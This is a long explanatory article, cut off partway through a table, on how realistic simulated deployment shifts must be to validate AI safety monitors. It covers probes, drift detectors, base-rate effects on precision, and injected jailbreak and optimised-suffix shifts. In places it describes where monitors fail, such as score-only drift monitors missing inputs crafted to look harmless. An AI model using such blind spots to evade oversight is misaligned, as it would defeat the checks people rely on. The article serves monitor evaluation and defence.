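# How Realistic Simulated Deployment Shifts Must Be to Validate Safety Monitors

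## Safety monitors, shifts and the ways to simulate them

A safety monitor is a system that checks the inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions of an AI system in use and flags possible harm. Developers of large language models use monitors to catch people who ask for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and to detect when someone hijacks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools). Developers build and tune a monitor on data gathered before release, but the data it processes afterwards is different and keeps changing as users bring new tasks, attackers try new methods, and developers replace the monitored model. Any difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it later processes is a distribution shift, and a shift that develops over time is called drift. Real failures are rare and discovered late, so developers simulate shifts before release and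 measure how well the monitor performs. How realistic the simulation must be depends on what they want to conclude from it.

### Content monitors and drift monitors

A content monitor judges each item (a prompt, an exchange or a step of an agent's work) by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers Google's Gemini computes internally while processing a prompt. Gemini computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The probe gives each prompt a score, and a score above a fixed threshold can trigger a countermeasure. To choose the threshold, the team collected separate sets of harmless prompts and attacks and minimised a weighted sum of the errors on them. A false flag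 on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare. A false flag on an innocent security question that resembles an attack counted less than half as much as a missed attack.

A drift monitor watches a stream of items or scores and signals that the population has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, attached one to the output of several safety classifiers. It stores the first 100 or 200 scores of a stream as a reference, then keeps a sliding window of the same number of recent scores and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

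$$D = \sup_x \left| F_{\text{window}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

If 95% of the reference scores lie below 0.5 and only 70% of the recent ones do, D is at least 0.25. To measure how large a gap chance alone produces, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, noted the largest gap in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those gaps. An alarm means that the scores look different from before, but it doesn't identify a harmful prompt, and there may not be one.

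Content monitors and drift monitors need different tests. A tester of a content monitor, such as the Gemini probe, can shuffle the items freely but must know the correct label for each one. A drift monitor has to be tested on whole streams, where the order of the items is essential and the label of any single item hardly matters. The tester needs many streams without a shift, to count false alarms, and many in which a shift begins at a known moment (the onset), to measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm.

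Success on one test is also weak evidence of success on the other. Suppose one exchange in ten thousand is harmful. A window of 200 scores then holds 0.02 harmful items on average. If attacks triple overnight it holds 0.06, a change that no comparison of distributions will pick up, though a good content monitor may catch every attack. Conversely, the start of the school year could change the traffic enough to set off a drift monitor while the content monitor keeps working well. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a harmful shift by its effect on the model's loss. The alarm should sound when the average loss since release exceeds its earlier level by more than a set tolerance. The method needs at least a few true labels in every round.

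### What can shift

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, defines drift as any change over time in P(X, y), the joint distribution of an item X and its label y. This definition covers three rather different kinds of change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the rule that separates harmful from harmless inputs, P(y|X), stays the same. For example, users of a coding assistant might begin to paste in whole code repositories, but a request to break into a bank is just as harmful with a million words of code around it. Lu and colleagues note that some authors call this virtual drift because the true boundary has not moved. A monitor that learned the boundary only from short prompts may still fail, and Kramár and colleagues found that long prompts defeated several probe designs.

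The share of harmful items may change, which statisticians call prior probability shift. After a hack makes the news, ten times as many people might ask the same kinds of harmful question. A content monitor would catch the same fraction of harmful questions and wrongly flag the same fraction of harmless ones, but a flag would be much more likely to be right.

What counts as harmful may also change. This is concept shift, a change in P(y|X). For example, a developer might allow working attack code for a flaw that vendors have already patched, then forbid it. The monitor would still give the same requests the same scores, but some of its answers would now be wrong. A drift monitor that tracks only inputs or scores would not detect this change.

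In practice these shifts occur together, and they do in tests as well. Leong's shifted streams move from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the wording and the share of harmful prompts change together, and either could trigger an alarm. Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. Lu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of drift: sudden; gradual, in which old and new items alternate until the new ones take over; incremental, which passes through intermediate states; and recurring, such as the changes that return each exam season.

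### Why labels are missing

Simulation is needed because usually nobody can check the monitor's decisions as they come in. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review of practitioners' views and the literature for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists missing ground truth among the main barriers, because true labels come late, cost a lot, or never arrive. Privacy rules limit who may read users' conversations, and human review is expensive. As Leong points out, a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error message, and a periodic offline check may take days or weeks to find the problem.

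Measuring how many harmful exchanges a monitor misses is harder when such exchanges are rare. If one exchange in ten thousand is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random exchanges a day will find one about every ten days and need almost three years to collect a hundred. Reading only the flagged exchanges is much faster and shows how many flags are wrong, but it can't reveal misses, because the monitor didn't flag them. A developer who wants to measure misses therefore has to start with examples already known to be harmful, which usually means writing or generating them, collecting them from past attacks, or hiring people to carry out attacks.

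### The measures, and what the base rate does to them

For a content monitor two rates matter most. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag. Neither depends on how common harm is. The base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful, enters when one asks what fraction of flags are right, a quantity known as precision. With π for the base rate, r for the share of harmful items caught (one minus the miss rate) and f for the false positive rate, the formula that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use is

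$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day the monitor would correctly flag 90 exchanges and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so about 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags would be correct. On a test set that is half harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

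*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions by other models, describes the trap as the base-rate fallacy: when the malicious event is rare, a detector with excellent nominal performance still produces mostly false alarms. The evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited had between 16% and 86% attacks or anomalies in their mixed test sets. Corrections for this can be too timid. *PreAct-Bench* adopts 8% as a realistic base rate, borrowed from the rate of malicious user queries, and Abbasi and colleagues test shares from 1% to 10% of an agent's sessions. Those may be sensible numbers for their settings, but they are far from one in ten thousand:

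| Share of items that are harmful | Flags that are right, false positive rate 0.1% | Flags that are right, false positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 8% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 15% |

In the bottom row, halving the false positive rate nearly doubles precision, to about 15%. Catching every attack while leaving the false positive rate at 0.1% would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. The difference between the two right-hand columns is hard to measure on a small test set, because 1,000 harmless prompts produce an average of one flag at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 0.5 flags at 0.05%. Telling the two rates apart takes at least tens of thousands of harmless prompts.

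Whether 8% is good enough depends on what a flag does. A thousand false flags a day are a nuisance, but perhaps an acceptable one for catching 90 real attacks, if each only adds an entry to a reviewer's queue. They are harder to justify if each one cuts off a user.

The same arithmetic makes it unreliable to fill in missing labels by having a language model label the traffic. If the labeller has true-positive rate r and false-positive rate f, it marks a share πr + (1−π)f of items as harmful. In the example this is 0.109%, about eleven times the true 0.01%, and nearly all of the excess comes from false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare violations in general. Subtracting f and dividing by r − f corrects the estimate, but only if f is known very precisely. If f is taken to be 0.11% when it is really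 0.10%, the corrected estimate of harm falls slightly below zero.

Drift monitors have two measures of their own. The false alarm rate is the share of unshifted streams on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the detection delay is the number of items, or the time, between the onset of a shift and the alarm. Stream length matters here as the base rate does above. A service with a million exchanges a day processes the equivalent of 2,000 streams of 500 items, so a false alarm rate of 5% per stream would mean about 100 false alarms a day. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the probability of ever raising an alarm without a harmful shift to stay below a chosen limit, however long the monitor runs. Leong's sliding-window threshold has no such guarantee beyond the stream length he calibrated it on. Average delay can also mislead if it covers only the streams with an alarm, because it then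 leaves out the shifts the monitor missed.

### Four ways to stage a shift

- In an injected shift, the tester inserts altered or harmful data into a stream at an onset of their own choosing. Because they know the onset exactly, they can measure false alarms and delay, which is why tests of drift monitors usually take this form.
- A tester can instead hold data back by date or by kind. In a temporal split they build the monitor on earlier data and test it only on later data; in the other variant they withhold a whole category, such as one subject area or every tool of a certain type.
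- Replay feeds recorded real traffic to a new model or monitor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply, in order to forecast how often that model would misbehave.
- A red-team campaign is an organised effort in which people or programs try to make a safeguarded system fail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for instance, asked participants to find a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight forbidden questions out of a guarded Anthropic model.

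Williams and colleagues forecast how a model will behave. A good forecast of that kind is not yet evidence about any monitor, although a team could run a monitor over the same recordings. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replay as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests, which seems right because the methods fail in different cases.

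The natural benchmark for all of them is a shadow deployment, in which the monitor runs on live traffic without acting on its decisions. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month, and their classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic. Even without labels, the flag rate is an upper bound on the false positive rate where harm is rare, because wrongly flagged exchanges cannot outnumber flagged ones. It does not show what share of harmful exchanges the monitor misses.

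### What a simulation can get right or wrong

Calling a test "realistic" is too vague, because a simulation has at least five parts, each of which can be realistic independently of the others.

The false positive rate depends heavily on the harmless background traffic, even within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the same safeguard flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one exam-style benchmark and 26% in a harder one. A false positive rate is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of the harmless items.

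The miss rate depends on the harmful items. Kramár and colleagues took theirs partly from security experts and partly from generated conversations that start innocently and escalate. A tester can't look up whether real attackers write like that.

The share and timing of harmful items determine precision and, for drift monitors, delay. If a test of a content monitor uses the wrong share, anyone with r and f can recompute precision for another base rate. Drift monitor results can't be corrected this way. If a fraction m of the window comes from the new population, the gap D shrinks to m times the gap between the pure populations, ignoring sampling noise. With a pure gap of 0.9 and an alarm threshold of 0.25, at least 28% of the window must be new to trigger the alarm. A stream that switches completely from harmless prompts to attacks reaches that share within a few dozen items, but one in which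 attacks rise to 1% of traffic may never reach it.

Whether an evaluation includes an opponent who adapts depends on how it is run, not on the data it uses. Recorded attacks, even authentic ones, come from people who were trying to beat some earlier system. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adjusted to the detector.

The last part to simulate is the monitored model's tools and environment. An agent's next step depends on what its last tool call returned, so an unrealistic environment leads it to take steps it would never take in a real one, and the monitor then judges those steps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) generated data for a cyber-misuse probe in two ways: by running the agent's commands in real, isolated containers, and by having a language model make up the replies.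 The second method is cheaper and covers systems that are hard to rebuild, such as a power plant's servers, but in long sessions the made-up replies can contradict earlier events.

Each way of staging a shift tends to get different parts right:

| | Harmless traffic | Harmful items | Share and timing | Adapting opponent | Tools and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected shift | Stored prompts | Tester's choice | Tester's choice | Usually none | Usually none |
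| Data held back | As in the records | As in the records | As in the records, unless the tester rebalances them | Past adaptation only | As in the records |
| Replay | Real, slightly old | Whatever users really sent | Real, slightly old | None, since users cannot react | Partly simulated if the new model calls tools |
| Red-team campaign | Needs a separate sample | Attackers' own work | Unrelated to real traffic | Yes | Varies |

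### What a test may predict

A test result can support four kinds of prediction, and they ask for very different amounts of realism.

An absolute rate is the most demanding thing to forecast. An example is the claim that a monitor will wrongly flag 0.1% of exchanges, or miss one attack in ten. Every part of the simulation that affects the rate has to be about right, because an error in any part carries over into the forecast.

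It is easier for a test to get the direction of a change right than the absolute rate. If a test doubles every false positive rate it measures, its absolute figures are wrong, but it still shows correctly whether a new version of a monitor raises fewer false flags than the old one. The comparison can mislead if the test's errors affect the two versions differently. Williams and colleagues similarly score their own forecasts separately on whether a predicted rate was close, whether it moved in the right direction, and whether the list of known problems omitted an important one.

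A test set with a badly wrong base rate can still rank monitors correctly. Precision depends on π and on the ratio of r to f, so the monitor with the better ratio has the higher precision at any base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect invented citations, relies on this kind of invariance. The order of the tools stays the same when errors are rarer, although each tool's precision falls sharply. A ranking by accuracy, however, can change with the base rate. Suppose monitor A catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and monitor B catches 80% with a rate of 0.1%. A is more accurate on a half-harmful test set (99% against 90%), but B is more accurate when one input in ten thousand is an attack (99.9% against 99%). A shift in the inputs can change the ranking under any measure, as Abbasi and colleagues found when agents used tools that were absent from the training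 data.

Showing that a monitor has an unknown failure requires the least realism. One attack that gets past the monitor proves that such attacks exist, even if the background traffic was artificial and the share of attacks was far from realistic, as long as the monitor and the system around it were real. Finding no such attack is much weaker evidence that none exist. If the monitor missed none of 3,000 randomly drawn attacks, its miss rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks from the same pool, and a determined attacker will look for others.

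## Injecting a shift at a known moment

To measure a drift monitor's delay, a tester has to know when the shift began, which is almost never possible with real traffic. If an alarm sounds in mid-March, the traffic may have changed the day before, three weeks before or not at all, so nobody can tell whether the alarm was prompt, late or false. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround for real data, in which researchers retrain a model after every alarm and check whether its predictions improve. But any improvement depends on the model's ability to relearn as well as on the quality of the detector.

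A tester who injects a shift knows exactly where it starts. Every item before that point comes from the old population, so any earlier alarm is false, and the tester can measure the detection delay from there. But the tester also has to decide what the new items are, how fast they arrive and what they replace, so the test may give a precise delay for a shift that would never occur in deployment.

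### Noise on images

Noise on images is the simplest shift to inject. The tester controls its severity with one setting, and the labels stay correct because a grainy photograph of a ship still shows a ship. Zhang and colleagues used noise to test their risk monitor, which tracks a model's average loss since release. They gave an image classifier photographs with slowly increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one photograph with its true label and 15 with labels guessed by a larger network. The true average loss passed the tolerated limit at step 600, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the photographs with true labels raised an alarm at about step 800, and one that used no labels from the noisy stream raised none.

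The same test was repeated on a small language model that answers exam-style questions. From step 200, the model received harder questions, chosen because a different model had got them wrong. The average loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with guessed labels and step 530 without them. Better guesses led to earlier alarms. The average alarm came at step 509 when a 3-billion-parameter model guessed the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

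Even in such a clean test, the position of the onset affects the delay. The monitor averages the loss since release, so a long good record dilutes a later failure. Suppose the loss jumps by Δ at step s and stays there, and the tolerance is ε. At step t the average has risen by Δ(t − s)/t, so it reaches the limit after a further

$$t - s = s\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta - \varepsilon}$$

steps, which is proportional to s. Had the harder questions arrived at step 2,000 instead of step 200, the average would have needed about 800 steps to reach the limit instead of 80. A team that wants to know how fast such a monitor will react after a year of service has to inject the shift after a year's worth of ordinary traffic, or at least do this calculation.

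### 800 streams of prompts

Text has no equivalent of the noise setting. Rewording a request can change how harmful it is, so the tester has to find or write new prompts. Leong did this for four safety classifiers. Two are small, with 86 million parameters each: a fine-tuned DeBERTa model and Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture but a different training history. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Leong prepared five sets of shifted prompts:

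- paraphrases of harmful prompts, written by GPT-4o
- harmful prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore
- long, mostly harmless texts with a harmful passage at the beginning, middle or end
- jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules) from public collections
- harmful prompts followed by a string of characters that a search program had optimised to fool a classifier

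Each shifted stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The drift monitor was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor described earlier, with windows of 100 or 200 scores and its threshold at the 97th percentile of 50 unshifted streams. Leong suppressed its alarms until the stream was two windows long. Every run also had a control, a separate stream of 500 harmless prompts. A run counted as a detection only if the shifted stream set off its first alarm at or after step 500 and the control set off none. Four classifiers, five shifts, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs.

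Of these, 694 met both conditions, or 86.8%. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, but in 68 runs an alarm came before the onset, in 45 the control set one off, and 7 of these runs had both problems. On the control streams, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, although the threshold was set to give about 3% for every classifier. With only 50 calibration streams, the 97th percentile depends on the two or three most extreme ones, so chance may account for some of the spread. The controls also came from the same pool of prompts as the calibration streams, so the rates on fresh traffic could be higher.

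The average delays, in prompts, over the successful runs were:

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimised strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The order of difficulty differs between classifiers. The optimised strings took the longest to detect through DeBERTa's scores but the least time through Llama Guard's. Paraphrases were fairly easy to detect with DeBERTa but were the hardest shift to detect with ShieldGemma. Size doesn't explain these differences, since Text-Moderation is as small as DeBERTa but its scores revealed the optimised strings faster than paraphrases. Leong also measured the correlation between how much a classifier's scores vary on harmless prompts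 and how long shifts take to detect with it. The correlation was 0.97 across the four classifiers, but only 0.21 among six related DeBERTa models. So a developer who finds that paraphrases are easy to detect with one classifier still knows little about how easy they are to detect with another.

The delays are short mainly because the shift is so large. With the longer window of 200 scores, Llama Guard's threshold was 0.163, so if the old and new scores did not overlap at all, about 33 new scores would trigger an alarm, ignoring sampling noise. On a service with a million exchanges a day, even the longest average delay in the table is about eight seconds. Delays in practice are unlikely to be this short, because real traffic doesn't change from entirely harmless to almost entirely harmful between one prompt and the next.

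### What the streams contained

Every change in wording comes with that sudden change in the share of harmful prompts, which is the main thing the design hides. A classifier that works well gives harmful prompts high scores however people phrase them, so the alarm may go off simply because the classifier is working. Isolating the effect of paraphrasing would require the same share of harmful prompts in both halves of the stream. Leong acknowledges this and describes the experiment as a test of detecting a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

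The shifted prompts also included refusals, because GPT-4o had sometimes declined to rewrite a harmful prompt and its reply had gone into the test set. In samples that Leong read by hand, refusals made up 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the Singlish prompts. In a small rerun without the paraphrases identified as refusals, the delay hardly changed for DeBERTa (38.0 to 37.8 prompts) and fell a little for Llama Guard (66.6 to 60.8).

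The long texts had a more serious problem. The program cut every text off after 1,000 characters, and these texts were between 2,152 and 6,098 characters long. In 200 of the 300, the harmful passage was in the middle or at the end, so the classifier read only harmless text. The monitor still raised alarms quickly, so the delays didn't reveal the fault. DeBERTa's alarm came after 24.5 prompts on average, when the window held about eight texts that still included a harmful passage. That was probably too few to trigger an alarm, so the monitor must have been reacting mostly to the unusual style of the harmless text. This is a valid alarm for a drift monitor, since the population had changed, but it doesn't show that the monitor can detect attacks hidden in long documents.

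Leong's jailbreak condition, labeled "temporal", uses 292 jailbreaks, with some repeated to make 300, inserted at step 500 like the other conditions. Despite the label, nothing shows that people wrote these prompts after the classifiers' training data was gathered. The condition therefore can't replace a chronological test, which uses dates to separate the data the monitor has seen from the data it hasn't.

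### Slower, smaller and messier shifts

Leong also ran several tests in which one part of the simulation was closer to real use. These tests were smaller than the main experiment, and most covered only DeBERTa.

Using real attack text made little difference. In a separate set of 20 runs with DeBERTa and Llama Guard, jailbreaks from public collections set off a valid alarm in 17, after 32.6 prompts on average. But the main experiment had already used these collections, and the share and timing of the attacks were as artificial as before, because the stream still switched abruptly from harmless prompts to only jailbreaks.

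Introducing the shift gradually had a much larger effect on detection delay. A sudden switch to paraphrases took about 28 prompts to detect from DeBERTa's scores. Detection took 94 prompts when the paraphrases gradually replaced the harmless prompts over 50 steps, and 210 when the replacement took 200 steps. In the 200-step case, the shift went undetected in one of ten streams.

The share of shifted prompts matters even more. Leong raised the share of paraphrased harmful prompts over 50 steps to a ceiling and held it there. With a ceiling of 30%, all 30 streams set off an alarm. At 20%, the monitor detected between 67% and 87% of them, depending on how Leong calibrated the threshold, and at 15% it detected between 33% and 57%. The amount of stored harmless traffic also has a strong effect. In another version of this test, also with a 30% ceiling, a monitor with 100 stored harmless scores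 caught 4 of 10 streams, while one with 500 could use a lower threshold (0.187 instead of 0.292) and caught all 10. An earlier version of the study had claimed that a rival method detected small shifts better. Leong withdrew the claim after finding that the rival had used 500 stored scores and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor only 100.

Other methods may do better when attacks persist as a small share of prompts. CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, adds up small deviations from the normal level until their sum crosses a threshold. In a simulation, it detected a constant 4% share of shifted prompts in at least 80% of streams, after about 930 prompts. The sliding window needed a 20% share to reach the same detection rate. The simulation made detection easier, because Leong drew the shifted scores from a fitted bell curve instead of measuring them and started each detector exactly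 at the onset. The lowest share tested was 4%, and if one exchange in ten thousand is harmful, attacks would have to become 400 times as common to reach it.

For a developer, the most useful of these tests changed only the harmless traffic. In the main experiment, all harmless prompts came from a single dataset. Leong built a more varied collection of 3,768 prompts that added general assistant conversations, code, creative writing and longer chats. With this collection, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong then recalibrated the threshold on the varied collection, and the rate fell to 2.6%.

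Real traffic could disturb the monitor more than this test did. Before the test, Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5. This eliminated 62% of the creative writing and kept many of the harmless prompts most likely to disturb the monitor out of the stream. The filtering also left code at about 2% of the collection instead of the planned 15%. Recalibration is still an easy remedy, because it needs only an unlabeled sample of the service's own traffic, provided that harm is rare in it. But a higher threshold makes real shifts harder to detect. Leong did not measure this effect, and the 86.8% comes from streams with the uniform harmless traffic.

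None of these changes helps when attackers craft inputs that the classifier scores as harmless, because a drift monitor that tracks only the classifier's scores will usually miss these inputs.

The study's main experiment is more reliable than its later tests. Leong is the only author, and the current version lists nineteen corrections. After fixing two programming errors, Leong reran all 800 main runs in October 2026, and the headline result moved only from 86.6% to 86.8%, so the main experiment is at least reproducible. For each setting of the later low-share simulation, Leong had planned 500 unshifted and 100 shifted streams but ran only 50 and 20. Two runs of the varied-traffic test also gave conflicting results for CUSUM's false alarm rate, which climbed towards 100% in one and rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other. Leong did not find out why. Until someone does, CUSUM's good result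 at a share of 4% justifies testing it on real traffic but not relying on it.

### Injecting drift into real datasets

Data stream researchers have been injecting drift for much longer, mostly into tables of numbers. Cerqueira and colleagues used seven real datasets, including electricity prices, forest cover and gas sensor readings. In each trial they shuffled the records, picked a random onset between 50% and 80% of the way through the stream, and altered every record after it. A simple classifier predicted each record's class, then learned from the correct answer. Most of the 14 drift detectors they compared monitored that classifier's errors. They ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and drift type. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set number of records of the end of the drift, ranging from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. To avoid inflated results,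 they tuned each detector's settings on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

Each of the four kinds of injected drift resembles something that could happen to a safety monitor. The table below gives F1 scores for sudden drift. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of drifts detected. SEED, one of the two most consistent detectors, tracks the classifier's errors, while ABCD(X) tracks only the inputs.

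| Injected drift | Rough counterpart for a safety monitor | SEED | ABCD(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop some records of one class | The share of attacks changes | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Give one class the label of another | The developer changes the policy | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Drop records with high values of one feature | One kind of request disappears | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Shuffle the columns | A software fault scrambles the input | 0.61 | 0.98 |

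Both detectors did best on scrambled columns, the drift that a safety team should worry about least, since a fault of that kind would probably show up elsewhere. They scored low on the other three kinds of drift. Some detectors with high detection rates were useless in practice. For example, GMA, which tracks a moving average of the errors, detected at least 97% of each kind of drift, but only 5–8% of its alarms were correct. Gradual drift was harder to detect than sudden drift. When one class became rarer, SEED detected 36% of sudden drifts and 27% of gradual ones.

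These results look much worse than Leong's, in which every shifted stream set off an alarm. The measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the size of the shift probably explains much of the contrast. Cerqueira and colleagues removed some examples of one class among several, whereas Leong replaced the whole population.

The ABCD(X) column is more relevant to safety monitors. A detector that tracks errors needs the correct label right after every prediction, and safety teams don't have it. Without labels, a rise in attacks is visible only in the inputs or the scores. ABCD(X) never detected the change in class shares, although such a change also alters the inputs. STUDD, another detector that works without labels, had an F1 of only 0.10.

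Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle the records to remove any drift already in the data, which would otherwise confuse the count of false alarms. But shuffling also removes daily, weekly and seasonal patterns and bursts of similar requests from one user, which are the ordinary variations most likely to set off a false alarm. Mixing sources was enough to multiply false alarms by five in Leong's varied collection, even without any pattern over time. A tester who keeps the original order gets realistic harmless variation but can no longer be sure that an alarm before the onset is false. The original order seems clearly better for a developer who wants to know how often the monitor will raise false alarms in use, though shuffled data will often be enough for comparing delays.

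Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, avoid shuffling by using real recordings whose drift points are already annotated, together with synthetic streams. They ran 10 detectors on 16 datasets, with nine configurations of a simple classifier supplying the errors. Their score combines three quantities:

$$M_1 = d\,(1-a)\,(1-\ell)$$

Here d is the share of drifts detected, a is the share of alarms that are false, and ℓ is the average delay as a fraction of the longest delay allowed. A detector that finds every drift scores 0.25 if half its alarms are false and its average delay is half the longest allowed. Repeated alarms during the same drift don't affect the score. Detectors again generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift.

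In a preliminary test on one synthetic stream, Iovine and colleagues changed only the classifier whose errors the drift detectors monitored. They used an older score that rewards long intervals between false alarms and penalises delays and missed drifts. With a naive Bayes classifier, the detector DDM came first, scoring 29.6 against 14.2 for CUSUM. With a decision tree, DDM's score fell to 1.1 and CUSUM led with 40.4. Leong found much the same with safety classifiers, where a drift monitor's performance can't be separated from that of the classifier it monitors. A developer who replaces the classifier therefore has to test the drift monitor again, even if the monitor's code hasn't changed.

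A detector's ranking also depends on the scoring rules and on its settings. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, ranked near the bottom in almost every comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues, even after tuning. Iovine and colleagues left all detectors at their default settings and found that Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms and scored competitively overall. They conclude that more datasets would not make such comparisons reliable as long as researchers disagree about what counts as a correct alarm.

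### The dispute over synthetic streams

Most tests of drift detectors use synthetic data. A generator produces records from a formula, for example by drawing random points and assigning them to two classes according to a threshold, then changes the formula when the drift is meant to begin. Cerqueira and colleagues object that these distributions are too simple and the drifts unrealistic, so nobody knows whether the conclusions hold for real data.

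Their own results only partly support the objection. When they ran the error-watching detectors on three synthetic generators, SEED, ABCD and STEPD did best in most cases. These three had also done best overall on the real datasets, so synthetic data would have worked about as well for choosing a detector. The scores themselves carried over badly. ABCD's F1 for sudden drift was 0.57 on one generator and 0.07 on another. Gradual drift was harder than sudden drift for most detectors on the real datasets but easier for nearly all of them on the synthetic streams, so a tester who relied on these generators would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which drifts to worry about. On one generator, the score of ADWIN, a widely used detector, was 0.26 for sudden drift and 0.54 for gradual drift.

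*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) offers part of an explanation. In place of real detectors, the study uses a simulated one that raises alarms at random. It rebuilds a classifier after each alarm and measures how the classifier's accuracy relates to eight measures of detection quality. High accuracy went with few missed drifts but also with more false alarms, presumably because every alarm, even a false one, gives the classifier a fresh start. Accuracy after retraining, the usual substitute for these measures when the onset is unknown, therefore favours oversensitive detectors. Komorniczak also cites an earlier study by Albert Bifet, which found that rebuilding the classifier on a fixed schedule gave better accuracy than any of the detectors it tested.

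The strength of these relationships depended on the generator. With four of the seven generators, drift caused clear drops in accuracy, and accuracy was related to detection quality. With the other three (SEA, Sine and Agrawal), both the drops and the relationship were small or barely visible. Cerqueira and colleagues used two of those three, and Iovine and colleagues used all three. If their versions behave in the same way, a detector that monitors errors has little to detect with these generators, and its low score reflects the generator more than the detector.

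Whether such a detector has failed depends on what the alarm is for. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a shift that hardly raises the loss isn't harmful, so a monitor is right to ignore it. A benchmark that counts every injected change as a drift would record this as a miss. Testers can distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones by reporting how much each injected shift changed the classifier's error rate, which they can always do because they have all the labels. Komorniczak could not repeat the analysis on real streams because nobody knows when their drifts began.

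## Holding back later data or unfamiliar kinds of data

Testers can test a monitor only on data newer than its training data (a temporal split), which uses a real shift instead of an invented one. They can also withhold a whole kind of data from training, such as every conversation in which an agent lies about its tools, and test the monitor on that. Both methods suit content monitors better than drift monitors because they provide labelled items but usually no exact time when the shift began.

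### How a random split leaks the future

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle the data, train on perhaps 80% of it and test on the rest. If the data change over time, shuffling lets the classifier train on examples from the period it is supposed to predict.

Suppose attackers invent one new jailbreak template each month, send 100 prompts that use it and then move on, so a tester has 1,200 prompts after a year. A detector catches every prompt whose template appeared in its training data and 40% of all others. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 prompts from each template into training and 20 into the test set, so every template is familiar and the detector catches every test prompt. Even if a template has only five prompts, the chance that all five land in the test set is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the tester instead trains on January to October and tests on November and December,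 both templates in the test are new and the detector misses 60% of the prompts. A service that released the detector on 1 November would have missed the same share over those two months.

The faster attackers switch to new templates, the more misleading the random split is. If half the prompts in November and December had reused older templates, the detector would have missed 30%.

### Three years of Android malware

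*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this leak on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It re-examined two well-known malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Researchers usually test such classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The scores below are F1, which here combines precision and the share of malware caught.

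| Choice of training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
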